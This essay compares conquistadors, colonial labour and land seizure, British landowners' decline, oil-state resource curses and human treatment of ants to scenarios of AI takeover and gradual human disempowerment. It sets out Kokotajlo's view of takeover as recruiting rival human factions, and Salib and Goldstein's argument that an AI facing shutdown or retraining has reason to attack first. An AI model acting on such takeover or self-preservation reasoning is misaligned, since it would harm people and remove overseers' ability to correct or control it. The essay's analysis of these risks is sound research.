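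Kokotajlo had already called local allies crucial, so he and Restall disagree less than it seems. A reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (2004) thought that Restall himself sometimes argued against straw men. The two differ more clearly on how often such expeditions succeeded. Kokotajlo denied that the conquistadors had many failures and a few successes. Restall says that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones, and gives the early attempts on Yucatán as an example, in a passage reprinted in the Far Outliers blog post *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012). He attributes the successes to disease, divisions among Indigenous peoples and steel swords, and thinks that expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. The three conquests therefore show that a small force can win, but they are poor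 evidence of how likely it is to win.

The longest argument was about the role of disease. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and, according to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*, contributed to the collapse of Aztec resistance. Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* describes the empire in Peru as weakened by civil war and an epidemic before Pizarro came. Readers including Matthew Barnett objected that Kokotajlo had credited technology and cunning for what disease had done. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, then withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories.

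Kokotajlo gave several reasons to doubt that disease explains the conquests. Smallpox arrived after Cortés had already entered the capital and won over the Tlaxcalans, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Afonso had no epidemic to help him. And even if disease had cut an empire's strength by 90 percent, a force outnumbered 10,000 to one would still have been outnumbered 1,000 to one. This last argument is the weakest, because an epidemic that kills commanders and leaves fields unharvested can reduce a state's power by much more than it reduces the population. The point about timing holds for the first year of the war, but it applies less to the siege, and less still to the following century, when new epidemics kept weakening anyone who might have driven the Spanish out. In a reply to a reader, Kokotajlo acknowledged that disease may have helped the Spanish betray their allies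 later.

Kokotajlo also tested himself, which few people who use historical analogies do. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, he recorded forecasts before reading further, and afterwards put Cortés's chances of success without smallpox at more than 10 percent and possibly more than 50. Unfortunately, he relied on William Prescott's history from the 1840s. Dyck, whose title refers to Prescott, blames him for a tradition in which European men act and Indigenous people play secondary roles.

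If the historians are right, an AI takeover might depend more on quarrels among humans than on any extraordinary weapon. Kokotajlo moved towards this view. His June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", where each victory brings in allies for the next. This is little comfort, since many human factions might accept a powerful AI's help against a rival.

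### What the Tlaxcalans got

The Tlaxcalans understandably misjudged what they were helping to create. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, explains that a dominant state in their region taxed its subjects but largely left their politics, religion and economy alone. Spain's allies therefore did not expect the direct rule it was beginning to impose. Kokotajlo notes that the Spanish later broke the treaties they had signed with these allies.

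Still, Tlaxcala did better than most. It kept partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century, and its leaders worked hard to protect that status. A history they sent to the Spanish king shows local people greeting Cortés with turkeys, whereas a map painted by the neighbouring Otomi shows mounted Spaniards beheading people in the same early encounters. Tlaxcalan soldiers also fought for Spain from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. It is hard to tell whether the Crown gave more weight to Tlaxcala's having once saved Cortés or to its continued usefulness.

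People who helped an AI gain power would have less evidence about how it would treat them than the Tlaxcalans had when they allied with the Spanish, because the Tlaxcalans already knew several empires run by human beings.

### Labour in Spanish America

The Spanish in Mexico and Peru wanted silver, food and to live as gentlemen, but they were far too few to do the work themselves. A reader of Kokotajlo's talk pointed out that they governed through local elites at first and took over existing systems of tribute and compulsory labour. The Crown gave many conquistadors an *encomienda*, a right to tribute and labour from particular communities. The holder also had a duty to protect the people of those communities and convert them to Christianity.

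The harshest system was the *mita*, which the viceroy of Peru adapted in the 1570s from an Inca labour tax. Communities across a huge area had to send about a seventh of their adult men each year to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Potosí alone took about 13,000. Mine owners there could also hire free labourers, but paid them considerably more than the men the state supplied, who could not refuse the lower wage. The mita lasted until 1812.

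Indigenous people had high instrumental value to the Spanish, so the Spanish used them rather than removing them, but this did not keep them alive. On Hispaniola, Spain's first colony in the Americas, forced labour, hunger and disease killed most of the population within a few decades. Colonists replaced the dead by raiding the Bahamas, which they nearly emptied, and then by buying enslaved Africans. An employer has little reason to look after a useful worker if a replacement costs less than decent food and rest.

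### Land in Australia

British settlers in Australia wanted pasture, mainly for sheep, and brought their own workforce. Britain shipped about 160,000 convicts there between 1788 and 1868. In 1835 a settler named John Batman tried to get land near present-day Melbourne by treaty, offering blankets, knives and flour. The governor declared the agreement void because he considered the land Crown property. Settlers occupied most other land without a treaty. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia have documented massacres between 1788 and 1930 in which colonists killed more than 10,000 Aboriginal people, and many other killings left no record.

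Cattle stations in northern Australia had trouble finding other workers, so many owners let Aboriginal families stay on their own country and used them as stockmen, often for little more than rations. In 1966 a tribunal ruled that the stockmen must receive equal pay from December 1968. Many owners then dismissed them, moved their families off the land, and turned to helicopters and motorbikes for mustering, much as farmers had replaced horses with tractors.

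How many people died under colonial rule is uncertain, mostly because nobody counted them beforehand.

| Region | Population before conquest or settlement | Later low population | Implied fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico | 5 to 25 million (1519) | About 1 million (early 1600s) | 80–96% |
| The Americas as a whole | 45 to 78 million (1492) | About 6 million (1600) | 87–92% |
| Australia | 300,000 to 1 million (1788) | About 100,000 (1900) | 67–90% |

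The later figures are rough too, but Spanish tax records make the Mexican figure fairly reliable. The range for the Americas covers only the middle half of the estimates that Alexander Koch and colleagues at University College London combined in 2019, so the real uncertainty is wider.

Most historians think disease killed more people than violence did. This limits what we can learn about AI from the table, since most of these deaths did not result from anybody's decision about how to treat the conquered. Spanish landlords, for example, would have preferred their workers to survive. But such decisions did cause overwork, hunger and eviction, which made epidemics deadlier and recovery slower.

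### The fur trade

In much of North America, Europeans and Indigenous people traded for two centuries before settlers took the land. The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670, kept a few hundred men at posts around Hudson Bay. Cree and other hunters trapped the beaver, prepared the pelts and carried them hundreds of miles by canoe. The company could not have done this work itself at a reasonable cost, and it could not force the hunters to do it, because they could stay away or sell to the French if they disliked the terms. The economic historians Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis found that the company paid more for beaver when French competition increased.

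Around the Great Lakes, France and Britain also wanted Indigenous nations as military allies. The historian Richard White called this region a "middle ground", where neither side could command the other. French officials gave presents every year and learned to settle killings by the local custom of giving gifts to the victim's family, though they preferred hanging as the punishment. The trade also spread smallpox and alcohol, and Indigenous nations fought one another for hunting grounds. But trade and alliance gave Europeans a reason to keep on good terms with people whose land they did not yet want.

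In North America, colonists and their governments came to depend less on Indigenous peoples as military allies and fur suppliers. Most importantly, settlers wanted land for farms. Britain drove France out of Canada by 1763, and after the War of 1812 neither Britain nor the United States much needed Indigenous allies against the other. Trappers had thinned out the beaver in many districts, and in the 1830s and 1840s hatters switched from beaver felt to silk.

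If the fur trade in a district earns $1,000 a year and the same land would earn $300 as farms, whoever controls the district earns more by leaving the trappers there. If a railway then raises the potential farm income to $5,000, the trappers are in the way, even though they trap as well as before. On the Canadian prairies, the Hudson's Bay Company gave up its claim to the land in 1870, and the government made treaties to open the land to farmers. When the buffalo herds collapsed about ten years later, officials withheld food from hungry Indigenous people to make them move to reserves.

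### How an AI's needs and restraints might differ

European colonists ate much the same food as the people they displaced and wanted the same river valleys. An AI would not need food, so it could put its computers in a desert, or in space as Van Belle suggests, and leave good farmland alone. But colonists also had to breathe the air and drink the water, which gave them some stake in keeping a country habitable that an AI might not have. An AI would also resemble the British in Australia more than the Spanish in Peru if it could bring its own workforce by copying itself and building robots.

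Moral opposition at home restrained colonists a little. In 1542 the friar Bartolomé de Las Casas, who had once held an encomienda, wrote the account of massacres that Winter discusses in *Conquest*. That year the Spanish king issued laws that banned enslaving Indigenous people and stopped encomiendas from passing to heirs. He also wanted to prevent a hereditary nobility from forming in the colonies. Colonists in Peru rebelled, and they killed the king's viceroy even though he had withdrawn the rule on inheritance. In Australia, the colonial authorities hanged seven men for the Myall Creek massacre of 1838, in which settlers killed at least 28 Aboriginal people. Other settlers continued the killings but took more care to hide them.

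In both places, the people who objected were months away by ship from the people who profited. A superintelligence might have no equivalent of those distant objectors, because humans would be its subjects and would have no king to petition. But its makers can try to shape what it wants, which nobody could do with Cortés. If it did care about humans, it would probably be far better than the Spanish Crown at getting its orders obeyed.

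The effect of rivalry is harder to judge. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* lists competition between AIs as one of the assumptions behind such comparisons that may be false. Kokotajlo expects AIs to coordinate well enough to take over even while they compete, as the squabbling conquistadors did. The fur trade suggests that rivalry can still help the weaker party, as long as the rivals need something from that party and none of them wins.

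### Whether law and trade could make peace pay

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. They hope to protect humans by deliberately creating incentives similar to those of the fur trade.

One argument starts from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. A company whose AI has somewhat different goals from its own will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the company. The AI can foresee this, so it has a reason to attack first, and hard enough that humans can never retaliate. Humans can foresee that too. The table below gives invented payoffs for each side, with and without trade.

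| | The other side keeps the peace | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| You keep the peace, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| You keep the peace, with trade | 10 | 0 |
| You attack | 4 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0). Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although both could have had 3, which makes this a *prisoner's dilemma*. With trade, a side does better by keeping the peace if the other side does too (10 against 4). But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so peace also depends on trust. Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs legal rights would also help build this trust, by signalling that humans mean to cooperate.

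A peace treaty would not work, they argue, because if one side broke it, nobody would be left to enforce it. A promise not to switch AIs off would not work either, since humans could go back on it. They propose instead that humans and AIs make a vast number of ordinary deals. People might, for example, provide computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. No single deal would be worth a war, and a war would end all future deals.

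The argument applies to AIs of what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power, a wide range around human level. Humans can control weaker systems, and stronger ones could reliably overpower humanity. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40 percent of the total from war, so both do better by dividing the resources peacefully and sharing the 20 percent that war would have destroyed.

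The result of the same calculation depends heavily on relative power. Suppose the AI would win 99 times out of 100 and the war would destroy only 1 percent of everything. War would then be worth about 98 percent of everything to the AI, so it would still prefer a peaceful split, but only one that left humans with less than 2 percent. If AI had made the world far richer, that share might be plenty to live on, or it might not include enough farmland.

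Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before war served it better than peace, because it would need to win with trivial losses and have hardly any use for human work. This seems too optimistic. By their own reasoning, an AI only has to expect to gain more by taking what humans have than it would lose in the fighting and in future trade. The settlers who took Australia were far from all-powerful, and they lost people and sheep, but the land was worth more to them than anything its owners had to sell. Salib and Goldstein concede that keeping humans alive could be more trouble than it was worth if an AI were short of something humans need, such as energy, but they reply that a more powerful AI might well remove the shortage, for instance by building fusion reactors.

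Their model also treats humanity as a single player. In Mexico, the Spanish made the decisive bargain with one local group at the expense of another. An AI with the right to make contracts could offer a similar bargain to one country or company.

Colonial courts give their proposal some support. From the 1590s a special court in Mexico City heard Indigenous people's complaints against Spaniards about land and labour, and sometimes ruled in their favour. The Crown had an interest in enforcing these rulings because Indigenous people paid it tribute. The Cherokee in the southeastern United States had treaties, a written constitution and a newspaper, and they traded with their white neighbours. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their territory. But white planters wanted the land, much of it for cotton, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce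 the ruling. In 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move west, and perhaps 4,000 of them died.

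## Landowners after industrialisation and citizens of oil states

Britain's landowning aristocrats, unlike the Cherokee, could enforce their own rights. In 1750 they sat in both Houses of Parliament, commanded the army, served as magistrates and had written much of the law of property. Their history is therefore a good test of whether legal rights protect people whose contribution is no longer needed.

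Some optimists expect humanity to become an aristocracy of this kind. Machines would do the work, and people would live on the income from owning them. But most people own very little, and would depend on a government that taxed the owners and shared out the money. They would be more like citizens of an oil state.

### Why owning land was not enough

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that the history of the aristocracy counts against the optimists. He notes that landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and political power. Canals, factories and railways needed huge investments, which should have favoured people with money. Yet within a century or two the aristocracy was a minor force at best.

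Beren's main explanation is that the most valuable kind of property changed. Land had been almost the only large asset, but then factories and mines began to earn far more. An aristocrat could in theory have bought a share of everything new, but nobody could tell in advance which workshops would matter. Many industrialists also grew by reinvesting their own profits, so they never needed an aristocrat's money. Index fund investors face the same problem today, because their funds hold big established companies and miss most start-ups.

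Landlords also lost the ability to charge tenants nearly all they could pay. Suppose a field yields £100 a year above a farmer's costs. Everyone knows this, so the rent will be close to £100. If a factory on the same field would make £1,000, the landlord, who knows nothing about factories, might ask for only £150. The industrialist keeps the other £850 and invests it. Beren expects AIs to gain wealth of their own in this way, because they will understand the new economy much better than the humans who finance it.

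Even a small loss of gains to newcomers matters if it continues long enough. In the calculation below, all wealth doubles each round. The original owners keep only part of the gains on their property, while newcomers take the rest and keep all of their own gains.

| Part of their gains the owners keep | Owners' share of all wealth after ten doublings | Owners' own wealth (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
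| 99% | 95% | 974 |
| 90% | 60% | 613 |
| 50% | 6% | 58 |

Beren thinks established owners probably kept less than half of the gains in past periods of rapid change. In the bottom row, they end up 58 times richer than before but with almost none of the economy. Beren forecasts roughly the same for people if the transition is peaceful. Their living standards would rise, perhaps enormously, while their influence over the future shrank towards nothing.

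He adds that owners often have little control even over what they do own. Shareholders know much less about a company than its managers, and the gap would be wider if the managers were AIs. Humans might therefore lose control of the economy while still legally owning shares in its companies.

### The British record

The economist Thomas Piketty estimates that farmland fell from nearly two-thirds of Britain's wealth in the early eighteenth century to less than 2 percent today.

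Industry enriched landowners for about a century before it hurt them, much as the railways at first created work for horses. Growing towns needed food, so farm rents rose. Some landowners also profited from coal under their estates or cities spreading across them. The Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal in 1761 to carry coal from his mines to Manchester. In the 1870s, a government survey showed that about 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that more than half of the country's richest men were landowners until about 1880.

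Cheap grain hurt British landowners. Railways and steamships brought wheat from the American prairies, and its price in Britain fell from about 57 shillings a quarter in 1877 to under 23 in 1894. Farm rents fell by roughly a quarter, and by much more in the wheat-growing east. This was partly a political defeat, because France and Germany protected their farmers with tariffs, while Britain had abolished its main grain tariff in 1846 and did not bring it back.

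Landowners lost political power more slowly. Parliament extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, but the House of Lords could still block any law. In 1909 it rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The Parliament Act of 1911 removed its power to block money bills and allowed it only to delay most others. The Lords passed the Act themselves, by 131 votes to 114, because the government had threatened to create hundreds of new peers who would vote for it.

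The top rate of estate duty, a tax on inheritance, rose from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent by 1919, and many families sold land to pay it. So competition from new kinds of property explains only part of the decline, and voting and taxation explain much of the rest. Beren's order of events still holds up fairly well. Landowners lost their economic lead first, then their veto, and then a good deal of their property, all by legal means.

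British law treated landowners gently by international standards. In Russia, the Bolsheviks abolished private landownership in 1917 without compensation. Japan paid its landlords when it redistributed their farms after the Second World War, but inflation had made the fixed prices almost worthless. All three groups had held good legal title, but its value depended on who controlled the state afterwards.

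Readers of Beren's essay disagreed about how badly the aristocrats had done. One said that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that people notice the families that stayed rich and forget the rest. Eighteenth-century Europe had three or four million nobles, and very few of their descendants live on rent from land.

Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the pessimistic forecast about wages, accepts that humans will probably lose their dominance but doubts that this has to be bad. In a reply to Beren, he argued that aristocrats were individuals with differing interests. Many gained from industry, and some became industrialists. He thinks they eventually came to care more about other people's welfare than about keeping their class on top. Some historical evidence supports him. By 1896 about a quarter of British peers were company directors, and a minor landowner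 today has medicine and comforts that no eighteenth-century duke could buy.

Barnett suggests that people could similarly come to regard AIs as worthy heirs, or even join them by uploading their minds to computers. One reader asked whether Barnett would like to hand over all his belongings in the same spirit. Another made the more useful point that winners usually include themselves in their own moral circle, but may not include us. British aristocrats lost power to people who saw them as fellow citizens and who wanted property to be safe because they owned some themselves. An AI might not see humans as fellow citizens or want their property to be safe.

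### Whether owners of AI could keep their share

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect some owners to do far better than the landed aristocracy did. They think Piketty was wrong about the past when he claimed that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next unless wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. When rich people built more factories, they needed more workers to run them, so wages rose and the return on each factory fell. Trammell and Patel compare these factory owners to people who own all the wells in a desert. If the well owners keep digging, water becomes so cheap that their total income drops.

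Full automation would remove this limit, because new machines would no longer need workers. Nearly all income would then go to owners, and those who saved the most would become richer than the others. Suppose two people each have $1 million earning 10 percent a year, and one reinvests 90 percent of the income while the other reinvests half. After a century the first is 42 times richer than the second, and someone who began with nothing and can no longer earn a wage still has nothing.

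Many people would start with almost no wealth. About a quarter of Americans have none or are in debt, while the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares held by households. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. For American incomes before redistribution, it is 0.42. Trammell and Patel suggest it could reach about 0.95 after full automation, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

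These forecasts conflict because they rest on different assumptions about who the newcomers are. The industrialists who overtook the aristocracy were people, and the law let them keep their profits. Trammell and Patel assume that future entrepreneurs will be AIs that people own and can leave to their children, so no newcomers will take a share. Beren assumes that AIs will be able to hold property, at least in practice. One of his readers wrote that if AIs were loyal to their owners, it would be as if the aristocrats had entered the Industrial Revolution with a large body of industrialists and workers devoted to making them richer.

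British history cannot settle this disagreement because its industrialists, unlike today's AIs, were not property. Current law fits Trammell and Patel's view, since an AI cannot own anything. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property and make contracts would let wealth pass from humans to AIs in the way Beren describes. Salib and Goldstein would presumably reply that a shrinking human share of wealth is better than a war.

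Either way, an owner needs a court that will uphold the claim. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* lists reasons today's property might count for little after superintelligence. AI might kill everyone, or rule so benevolently that wealth stopped mattering. The author thinks it more likely that voters would tax idle trillionaires until their fortunes levelled out. Trammell and Patel also favour a steep tax on capital, but they warn that it would have to be nearly worldwide, because a factory that needs no workers can move anywhere.

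### How oil is supposed to spoil a government

That hope depends on governments still answering to voters. The essay that Astral Codex Ten was discussing, by Rudolf Laine, describes the best outcome as "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", with AI in place of oil. Most oil states are not much like Norway. The resource curse is the claim that states living on oil or mineral income invest less in their citizens and answer to them less. Political scientists call such states *rentier states*, because they live on rent from a resource. The argument has several steps:

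1. A government earns most of its income by selling oil abroad. A few thousand workers, many of them foreign, can produce it.
2. The government therefore has less need to tax its people.
3. It also gains less when they are healthy, educated and productive.
4. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends its money, and cannot threaten to withhold it.
5. The government uses some of the oil money to reward supporters and pay the police, which makes it harder to remove.

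To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose it costs $20,000 to educate a child, and the education adds $100,000 to the child's lifetime earnings. A government that taxes earnings at 30 percent gets back $30,000, which is more than it spent. A government that taxes them at 5 percent gets back only $5,000. It may still pay for the education, but it needs a reason other than tax revenue.

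Drago's *The Intelligence Curse* argues that AGI will displace people much as coal displaced wood as the fuel of civilisation. He and Laine expanded the idea into a series of essays in 2025. They argue that companies would stop hiring people and that governments would live on taxes from AI companies, as Saudi Arabia has lived on oil. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and Drago and Laine suggest watching for that share to rise towards the levels of oil states. Parents may well go on wanting human teachers, they write, but the state would no longer have a financial reason to pay for the school.

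They expect this curse to be stronger than the oil curse. Even Saudi Arabia has a reason to develop other industries and train its people for them, because its oil will run out. AI will not run out, and it could also replace the soldiers and officials every oil state still relies on.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because they cannot run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always applied. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey and officials who will turn up for work, and either group can refuse. If AI generated the tax revenue and did the work of police and clerks, elections might continue, but a government would lose little by ignoring the results.

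One reader of Drago and Laine objected to using oil as a model for AI, because an oil field has a fairly predictable value, while an AI company has to keep spending because its rivals are always building something better or cheaper. If competition pushed the price of AI down to its cost, there would be little rent for anybody to live on, and the gains would go to the people who used AI.

### What the statistics show

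*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) is the best-known early test. Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to compare each country's reliance on oil exports with its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later. After adjusting for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the country's earlier score, he found that a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have.

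Other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to them. The damage was also greater in poor countries. For a country of twenty million people that finds a field producing $10 billion of oil a year, the model gives these results:

| Income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy score after five years |
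|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

Ross also tested the step about taxes, which matters most to the writers on AI. Countries that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, but when he controlled for those taxes, the effect of oil shrank by only 17 percent. By this crude test, most of oil's harm to democracy comes about through something other than taxes.

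A more serious weakness appears in a footnote. When Ross compared each country only with itself at other times, a method called *fixed effects*, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. This method is one way to account for the many differences between countries with and without oil that statistics miss, such as how their borders were drawn.

The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used comparisons of this kind to make the main case against the resource curse. In a 2011 analysis of data going back to 1800, they found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Some of their tests suggested a benefit. They judged that at most eight of 53 countries that relied on resources might have suffered politically.

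Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined the same data and accepted the result up to the 1970s. They pointed out that most of those years provide no evidence about oil's effects, because no country produced even $100 worth of it per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit until the 1970s. Oil money could free governments from depending on taxpayers only after they nationalised the industry. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate, but after 1980 those without it did so more than twice as often.

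They also found that the count of 53 countries doesn't by itself show how oil affected democracy. Many oil states became more democratic, but so did most of the world, and the oil states changed more slowly.

This is a good reply, because the theory was always about money that reaches the government, but it isn't conclusive. Andersen and Ross looked for a break in the 1970s after seeing that the longer record showed no pattern, and the years since 1980 include only one large wave of democratisation, which largely didn't reach the Middle East. Some political scientists think events peculiar to that region explain the whole pattern.

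Later work has not settled whether oil hinders democracy. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier research and found a real negative link that varied a good deal between regions. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect. *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimates that big discoveries left countries' level of democracy 8 percent lower on average than it would have been without them. India and Colombia, which were already quite democratic, showed no significant change.

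On balance, oil probably helps dictators stay in power, and Ross (2013) summarises the research the same way in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. There is much less evidence that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships. This is somewhat reassuring for people who now live in democracies, but no oil state has ever been able to do without its people as completely as Drago and Laine imagine.

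Weaker accountability does not always mean neglect. By one estimate that follows countries over time, resource wealth improved education and lowered infant mortality even as it weakened democratic institutions. But across 167 countries between 1961 and 2011, those with little petroleum did better at reducing deaths among small children. *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* (2021) offers a way to reconcile these results, arguing that among dictatorships, oil does the most harm where the ruler expects to lose power soon and so spends the money on cronies.

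### Oman, Norway and Alaska

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by one man since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, one of the fastest declines anywhere. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed desperately poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

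*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the resource curse to argue that governments should tax AI soon, before they lose their reason to care about citizens. The advice about timing may be sound, but the paper also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly false of Saudi Arabia and Oman.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that Oman and Equatorial Guinea differ because rulers prefer to keep oil money for themselves but share it widely when they face a serious threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power in 1970 in the middle of a rebellion. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would survive AI, because a government with automated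 surveillance and armed drones would have little to fear from a crowd.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful. They argue that people who are no longer needed for production may still be able to cause destruction, for instance with engineered viruses, and that this could give them enough leverage to demand a say. A member of Kulveit's team replied in the comments that a virus threatens people much more than it threatens a government run on machines. If the threat did work, a government would have a reason to want fewer people around. The reply seems right, and most people would not want democracy to depend on the threat of biological attack.

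The Gulf states also show that how well people are treated need not depend on how useful they are. Citizens make up just over a tenth of Qatar's population. They receive free healthcare, free schooling and well-paid government jobs, although the economy could manage without most of their work. Migrants, who built the stadiums and towers, have had far fewer rights. One would expect the reverse from the incentives that Drago and Laine describe. Citizenship and family ties to the rulers protect Qataris, while migrants have neither and get little protection from being indispensable.

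Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. The government has put its oil income into a fund worth more than $300,000 for every inhabitant, and the country is among the richest and most democratic in the world. But Norway already had honest officials, working courts and a long history of voting when it found oil in 1969. Similarly, in an economic model described by Princeton University, places with more education and social trust before extraction begins are much more likely to escape the curse, though a fall in prices can still push them into it.

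*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, contrasts Norway with Congo. One reader objected that the two countries differ in too many ways to prove that good institutions made the difference. That is true of this pair, but the results for India and Colombia also suggest that institutions matter. If the pattern carries over to AI, countries would do best to settle how to share the income before it arrives.

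Alaska shows how such an arrangement can work and how secure it is. The state has saved part of its oil income since 1976, and since 1982 it has paid every resident an equal yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Its politicians fear ignoring the public, at least on the dividend, even though the state abolished its income tax in 1980 and by the logic of the curse they should be free to do so. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and he abandoned his bid for re-election two years later. Residents sued, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature decides each year what to pay, whatever the formula in the law says. Alaskans therefore have no firm right to the money and rely on their votes to make politicians keep paying it.

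### From a government to an AI

In all these cases a human government decides how to treat people, and oil only provides the money. Drago and Laine's forecast is also mainly about humans: the politicians and company owners who would have AI and no longer need workers. It could come true even if every AI did exactly what its owner told it. So the resource curse, even if entirely real, is evidence about how human rulers would treat other humans.

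The analogy supports a conclusion about AI itself only if control passes from the rulers to their machines. The reader who objected to the comparison of Norway and Congo noticed that Drago and Laine leave this step out. Their account seems to require AI that can do every job but stops improving before it becomes dangerous to the people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues do describe such a transfer, in which companies and ministries hand over decisions because AI makes them faster and better, those that refuse fall behind, and eventually no human can follow what the systems are doing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress while people lose power. Oil states have had interruptions in revenue, and falling prices have sometimes forced their rulers to bargain with the public again.

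The argument about incentives also depends on what the AI would want. It assumes a ruler who mostly cares about money and staying in power. That is a fair assumption about dictators, since many have been like this, but it is less obviously fair about an AI, whose makers have at least some influence over its goals. An AI that cared about people for their own sake would fund schools even if it didn't need the tax revenue. Without such concern, it might be worse than the president of Equatorial Guinea, who is human, has relatives to look after, and needs doctors and bodyguards.

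Finally, it matters whether AI would need the land that people use. Equatorial Guinea's oil lies mostly under the sea, so its rulers could grow rich and leave villagers to farm as before. People can survive that kind of neglect. Kulveit and colleagues share the worry, raised in Barnett's wage forecast, that machines could outbid people for land and therefore for food. Cheap wheat reduced the income of nineteenth-century landlords, but they could still afford food.

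## How humans treat ants, farm animals and pets

Landlords and oil-state rulers had to deal with people who could vote, strike or rebel. Animals can do almost none of this, so how humans treat them depends mostly on what humans want. People eat some animals, enjoy the company of others, and want to farm the land where many more live.

### Why people do not trade with ants

A common reply to the suggestion that a superintelligence might trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants. People usually mean that ants have nothing worth buying, and that humans could take it if they did. Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, disagrees in her essay *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023). She argues that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, looking for smoke inside walls, digging tunnels and driving other insects off crops. Humans can't get these services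 by force, because force would only kill the ants.

Grace also estimated what it would cost to hire ants as cleaners. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if the food is as cheap as sugar. Perhaps $5 would tempt the colony away from foraging, while a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. Meat ants take weeks to strip a small carcass, which Grace calculates is about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than that.

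Grace thinks humans don't trade with ants mainly because they can't tell the ants what they are offering. Ants might also be unable to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier. Even a simple agreement would help both sides, such as a plate of honey in the garden for any colony that left the kitchen. AI systems can already talk to people, so the main reason humans don't trade with ants would not apply to them. Grace admits that another difference is less comforting. Ants can do many things that humans can't, whereas an advanced AI would eventually be able to do everything humans do.

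At least one wild animal has an arrangement with people like the one Grace imagines. In parts of Africa, a bird called the greater honeyguide leads people to bees' nests. The people take the honey and leave the wax, which the bird eats. Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found in Mozambique in 2016 that when honey hunters used their traditional call, their chance of finding a nest with a honeyguide's help was 54 percent, compared with 17 percent when they used other sounds. But the custom has faded in places where people buy sugar or keep their own hives, because they no longer need the bird's help, even though it can communicate as well as ever.

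Commenters on Grace's essay made a similar point about AI. One listed four conditions for trade with ants: people can communicate with the ants with little effort, the ants keep bargains, they reliably do some useful task, and no technology (including ants redesigned to eat less) does that task with fewer resources. Humans might well meet the first three conditions for trade with AI, but the commenter expected them to fail the fourth.

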